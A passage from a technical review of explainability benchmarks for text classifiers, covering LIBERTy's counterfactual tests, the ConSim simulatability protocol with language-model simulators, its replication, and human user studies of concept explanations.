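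Toker and colleagues' criticism of the earlier benchmark also applies, in a different form, to their own. The texts available for matching came from the same causal model and the same language model, GPT-4o, as the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini's edits did not. They consider this a legitimate advantage for matching, because a good explanation should reflect how the data arise. Still, each benchmark favours methods whose texts are produced in the same way as its reference texts.

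### The encoder trained on the same task

The best matching method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the same label as the models it explains. When the explained model is also a DeBERTa trained on that label, the encoder is close to a copy of it, and the error was 0.16 and order-faithfulness 0.88. For GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, the error was 0.48 and order-faithfulness 0.70.

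The advantage almost disappears for Llama. Averaged over the three datasets, the published results are 0.41 and 0.58 for the trained encoder, and 0.42 and 0.57 for the general sentence encoder. Llama is difficult for any method to explain because its outputs changed by similar amounts whichever concept changed. On the nurse interviews, the changes ranged only from 0.21 to 0.23 across the seven concepts, so the correct order of the concepts depends on tiny differences.

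Toker and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on the label places texts close together when they are similar in ways that matter for the task. This is plausible, but training on the label could also make the matches worse. The encoder places texts with the same label close together, so the best match will often get the same prediction as the original, and the estimated effect will be too small. On the restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues found that using a single match from an encoder trained on star ratings gave an average error of 0.66, the same as using a random match.

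The two studies used different encoders and different numbers of matches, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal. Anyone who wants to use this method on a new task should therefore test it on that task first.

### Synthetic texts and assumed graphs

Results on texts written by GPT-4o may also not apply to texts written by people. Toker and colleagues had 13 annotators check a sample. The annotators rated the realism of the counterfactuals at 4.44 out of 5 and could find or infer 94% of the concept values in the texts. For the CVs, this figure was 85%, so the model may barely be able to detect some of the changes. Toker and colleagues add that language models write a growing share of the texts that other models process.

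GPT-4o writes each text from scratch, so details unrelated to the concept can change. In one published pair, a male nurse in psychiatry becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The name James and a remark about having first trained for a different licence also disappear. Toker and colleagues call the measured effects exact because their data-generating process includes GPT-4o's way of writing, but the lost remark is still noise for a user who wants to know the effect of gender.

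The causal graphs are simplified, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that they describe the real world. They argue that this doesn't matter because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whatever the model has learned. This only partly answers the objection that the graphs are simplified, because the measured effect depends on the graph as well as on the model.

Suppose a model bases its predictions only on education. In the CV dataset, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and therefore the model's prediction, so the benchmark records an effect of gender. If the causal graph had no link from gender to education, the benchmark would record no effect of gender for the same model.

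Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. An employer could use the first to see how the model's decisions would differ between men and women if the graph were right. The second describes what the model itself responds to. A method that examined the model's hidden representations and found no use of gender would be right about the second question, but LIBERTy would count its answer as an error. The restaurant reviews come closer to answering the second question, because the workers tried to keep everything else fixed.

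### Consequences for latent concepts

In both benchmarks, the most accurate methods compare the model's outputs for whole texts and need no access to its hidden representations, although the best one in LIBERTy uses representations from a separate encoder. Methods that probed or edited the explained model's representations generally did worse. The main exception is INLP on BERT, when scored by cosine distance. Some of the others were at a disadvantage because they had no information about the direction of the change or estimated a different quantity.

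Comparing texts can measure how much an applicant's education matters to a prediction, but it can't show where or in what form the model represents education, as latent concepts are meant to. Someone also has to choose the concepts, label texts with them, and obtain versions of the texts in which a concept has a different value.

Neither benchmark has tested clusters or sparse autoencoder features, because nobody can directly write counterfactual texts for them. A cluster of training reviews, for example, has no name in advance and no opposite value. Toker and colleagues mention LACOAT as related work but don't include it among their eight methods.

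One could still test such methods indirectly. For a sparse autoencoder, one would find the features that change between the two texts of a pair, such as those that respond to the rude waiter but not the friendly one. One would set these features in the original to their values in the counterfactual and check whether the model's output changes by the measured amount. This would also avoid the main weakness of the LEACE test, because the features would take their values from a real text with friendly service instead of an average over all texts.

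## ConSim: can an explanation help predict the model?

Simulatability measures how well someone who has seen explanations of a model can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. It tests whether the explanations are useful to a reader, whereas CEBaB and LIBERTy compare an explanation's estimates with measured effects. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of simulatability test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the text.

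Many explanations give away the output for the text they explain, so Hase and Bansal used separate texts for explaining and testing in their forward test. They also measured how well people did without explanations. They chose equal numbers of texts that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly, because otherwise people could get a high score by working out the right answer themselves.

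Studies with people are expensive, so *ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, replaces the people with a language model called the simulator. As far as the team knew, nobody had measured simulatability for concept explanations before.

### The protocol

One of the classifiers in the study assigns short biographies to one of ten occupations. The simulator first gets a description of this task and a global explanation, which lists a few typical words for each concept and the most important concepts for each occupation. In the paper's example, two concepts support "dentist", one with the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and the other with "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india".

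Next, the simulator receives 20 biographies with the classifier's predictions. Each one can come with a local explanation, which lists the concepts that contributed to the prediction. The simulator then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new biographies without explanations, and its score is the share it gets right.

The simulator learns little from the concept about teeth that it couldn't guess. The concept about India is more informative, because it suggests that the classifier may be more likely to predict "dentist" when a biography mentions Delhi. The simulator could use this to predict a mistake, such as an Indian physician being classified as a dentist.

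The importance of a concept is its activation multiplied by a gradient:

$$\varphi(u) = u \odot \nabla_u f_c(u), \qquad \Phi_c = \max_{u:\ \hat y(u) = c} \varphi(u)$$

Here $u$ contains a text's concept activations, $f_c$ computes the logit of class $c$ from them, and $\hat y(u)$ is the predicted class. The local importance $\varphi$ applies to one text. A concept's global importance $\Phi_c$ is its highest local importance among the training texts that the classifier assigns to class $c$, so a single unusual text can make a concept look important for the whole class.

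The concepts come from the last layer before the output layer, so if the output layer is linear, a concept's local importance is its exact contribution to the logit, as in a linear concept bottleneck. If two concepts contribute 3 and −1, dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives 0.75 and −0.25. The prompt shows these as "++" and "−" because symbols worked better than numbers in early trials. It leaves out concepts whose normalized importance is below 0.05 in absolute value.

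Some prompts contain only the global explanation, some add the 20 examples, and some add both the examples and the local explanations. Each type has a version that hides the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". The baselines are the same prompts without any explanations.

### Combining 24,560 settings into a ranking

Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't directly comparable, so the team treated each setting as a vote. A setting is one combination of dataset, classifier, sample of texts, prompt type and so on. For methods $i$ and $j$ with scores $a_{s,i}$ and $a_{s,j}$ in setting $s$, the win rate is

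$$P_{ij} = \frac{100}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[a_{s,i} > a_{s,j}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_{s,i} = a_{s,j}] \Bigr)$$

and a method's rank among the set of methods $M$ depends on how many opponents it beats or ties with:

$$\mathrm{rank}(i) = |M| + 1 - \sum_{j \in M} \mathbf{1}[P_{ij} \ge 50]$$

Each method also ties with itself, which adds 1 to its sum. Suppose A beats B in 60% of settings and C in 52%, while B beats C in 90%. A's sum is 3, so its rank is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. B ranks second and C third. A's 52% win rate over C counts as much as B's 90%, and win rates don't measure how large the differences in score were.

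The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator in 24,560 settings, although an appendix gives the number as 23,360. They covered four datasets and classifiers built on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3 8B. The team used separate texts to choose the number of concepts, from 3 to 500. All the prompts together cost about seven dollars, and this low cost makes it appealing to use a model instead of people.

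The table shows the ranks for the extraction methods, including non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which COCKATIEL uses. Equal numbers are ties.

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
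| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF came first on every dataset, but it worked only with versions of DistilBERT and T5 modified to have non-negative activations. It also came first in a smaller set of experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as simulators. Overall, principal component analysis and SVD did worse than no explanation. On IMDB, only NMF did better than no explanation.

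These ranks combine prompts that showed the class names with prompts that hid them, and the two kinds gave very different results. When the names were visible, the team found no significant difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself instead of using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the names were hidden, and even then local explanations added nothing to the global ones.

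The team also compared the ranking with those from eleven other measures. Simulatability correlated positively with measures of how accurately the concepts reproduced the classifier's activations and outputs. It correlated negatively with measures of complexity, such as the number of concepts active in a text. The team concluded that simulatability captures a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. SVD scored well on several reconstruction measures but came last in simulatability, so accurate reconstruction alone isn't enough. The paper calls the reconstruction measures faithfulness metrics, but they don't test whether the classifier uses each concept.

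### A replication with small gains

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and a mostly new team published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used different classifiers and six datasets, and had the simulator predict one text at a time in most experiments. They drew 50 samples of texts for each combination of dataset and classes. Some of the classifiers' activations were negative, so the team replaced NMF with semi-NMF, a variant that allows negative values.

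The methods ranked in broadly the same order with Qwen 3.5 9B as the simulator. Sparse autoencoders came first, followed by independent component analysis and semi-NMF, whose order depended on the prompt format. Principal component analysis and SVD were again near the bottom with the original format.

The extraction methods had similar average scores despite their different ranks. When class names were visible, sparse autoencoders beat each of the other methods in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but their average score was only 0.013 to 0.018 higher. With Qwen, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4 as simulators, concept explanations generally improved the score by one to three percentage points over the matching baseline. With Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker simulator, explanations lowered the average score.

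The replication also tested LIME, a token attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of a text, and short justifications written by a language model. Concept explanations gave the largest gains with the three stronger simulators. LIME improved scores significantly only with Qwen, and the written justifications did so with none of them. These results slightly favour concepts over word scores.

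### Answering the question instead of predicting the classifier

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested simulators with prompts that contained the task and the class names but no examples or explanations. These prompts gave no information about the classifier, yet the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

Half of the selected texts are ones the classifier got wrong. A simulator that always gave the true label would match the classifier on the correct half and never on the other half, for an expected score of 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It can do this without any information about the classifier if both make the same mistakes. For example, both could answer "physician" for a biography of a surgeon that mostly describes general medical care.

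IMDB shows the problem most clearly because the simulators classified its reviews well, matching the true labels more than 90% of the time when given only the class names. Their agreement with the classifier was close to 50% with every type of prompt, as expected if they simply classified the reviews correctly.

Adding information to the prompt often didn't change the simulators' answers. Across all datasets, any two prompt types led to the same answer for 77% to 90% of texts. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, including its mistakes, generally made their scores worse.

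One example in the replication uses biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. For "dentist", the first concept from a sparse autoencoder had the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry", "teeth", "board-certified" and "registry". The first concept from SVD had "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", and it counted against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on these biographies.

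The SVD description isn't necessarily worse. The same concept counted in favour of "physician", so it may reveal that academic language pushes the classifier from "dentist" to "physician". A simulator would be less likely to guess this than to guess that dentists work on teeth. The equal scores could mean that both explanations were equally useful, or that the simulator made little use of either. The second seems more likely, because the answers changed so little between prompts.

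People can take the same shortcut. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants saw 20 reviews with a model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new ones. They were already quite accurate before seeing any explanations, which left less room for explanations to help.

Explanations had the clearest effect on the most difficult dataset, which required distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance. The simulators could rely less on their own answers there. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues take this as further support for the shortcut hypothesis, but they don't claim to prove that simulators ignore explanations.

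### Using the explanation to decode the labels

Hiding the class names was meant to prevent this shortcut, but the explanation may still reveal which occupation each label stands for. If the possible answers are "Class_0" and "Class_1", the simulator can't answer correctly by recognising a surgeon's biography alone. But if "Class_0" has a concept with the words "surgery" and "surgeons", the simulator can infer that it means "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself.

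The replication measured this problem with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which has one concept per class, named after the class. For a text classified as "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier works, and when class names were visible, the baseline's score differed by only 0.002 from the score with no explanation.

With hidden names, it outperformed every real method. Its average score was 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder's and 0.138 higher than the score without explanations. So the sparse autoencoder's explanations improved the score by about 0.116, much more than with visible names. Some of this gain was probably easy to achieve, because a third of the comparisons used prompts without examples. In those, the simulator without explanations could not learn what the labels meant, so it had to guess.

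The sparse autoencoder's gain may have come partly from concepts that helped to predict particular mistakes, and not only from decoding the labels. The score can't separate the two, and a method can score highly without explaining anything about the classifier. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, since a concept described by "scalpel" and "operating theatre" would reveal the label just as well.

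### What remains of the original ranking

Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and NMF or its variant did better than principal component analysis and SVD in both studies, despite different classifiers and simulators. This ranking is probably not an accident, but it is less clear what it measures. The original study found clear gains only when the names were hidden, which gives an obvious advantage to concepts that correspond to one class. For example, the autoencoder's "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify the class immediately, but SVD's "Scholarship" and "Professor" don't.

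In a related explanation, the original team suggested that principal component analysis and SVD did poorly because they pack as much information as possible into a few concepts. Such concepts are harder to read, so the ranking may still be a useful guide to readability, but it is weak evidence about which method best explains a classifier's behaviour. NMF's first place also remains unconfirmed, because the replication tested only semi-NMF.

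Poché, Jourdan and colleagues recommend testing on more texts that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier had mislabeled 80% of the texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 0.2. They also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, a baseline that reveals the labels, and several simulators, preferably capable ones. They advise using enough samples for stable results and reporting the size of differences as well as their statistical significance. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

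### Word lists or written descriptions

The protocol can also compare ways of naming the same concepts. The original study described each concept by the five words that activated it most, plus the five that activated it least if the concept could take negative values. The team also had OpenAI's o1 model suggest labels and example sentences for the task, then gave each concept the label whose sentences activated it most. The word lists did better in most cases.

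The team expected better results if a language model described each concept from the texts that activate it, as researchers often do for sparse autoencoder features, but considered this too expensive to test at scale. The replication compared a language model's descriptions with lists of the words that most activate each concept. The word lists scored significantly higher in five of the six prompt types. The sixth, which hid the class names and gave no examples, showed no significant difference.

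Word lists did better than generated descriptions in all three prompt types with visible class names, even though the simulator had no labels to decode. When labels are hidden, lists might also help the simulator decode them, since they often contain the class name or a closely related word. A generated description may omit details that a list preserves, or it may be wrong. LACOAT's annotators similarly found clusters helpful more often than ChatGPT's summaries of them. But ConSim's comparison used only one simulator, and a language model may be better than a person at identifying what five loosely related words have in common.

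### Tests with people

The ConSim paper acknowledges that it has no proof that people would produce the same ranking. Hase and Bansal tested something close to a concept explanation on 32 trained undergraduates. Their prototype model classifies a text by finding the most similar of several learned vectors, then shows the user a training example for that vector and the words that mattered most. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for film reviews. Prototype explanations raised this by 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.7 points. None of the five methods tested, including LIME, significantly improved predictions on text.

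Prototypes did help in counterfactual tests when Hase and Bansal combined the results for film reviews with those for a dataset about people's incomes. The gain was 9.5 points, but this was the only significant result among ten such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. They also found no evidence that users made better predictions from explanations they rated more highly, so ratings like those for LACOAT can't replace testing users' predictions.

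Letting people explore more freely doesn't necessarily help them predict a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change texts and immediately see the new prediction and explanation. They still predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't improve their predictions, even for a simple linear model.

A more recent study reported much larger gains. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, introduced ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns its own concepts and uses a language model's feedback to make them easier to understand. They recruited 24 people to predict the outputs of classifiers for beer reviews and news articles. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with each type of explanation. ProtoTEx is another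 prototype-based classifier.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 86.7 |

However, participants saw an explanation of the same text whose label they had to predict. It showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could often read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal had tried to avoid this problem. The classifiers also labeled about 80% to 90% of the texts correctly, so participants could do well by classifying the texts themselves.

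The differences between the best methods are small too. Each dataset had 20 texts, and three people answered each question, giving 60 answers per method. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL amounts to one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news articles. Sun and colleagues show that people can read a prediction from a concept explanation, but to show that people had learned how the classifier behaves, the test would need new texts without explanations.
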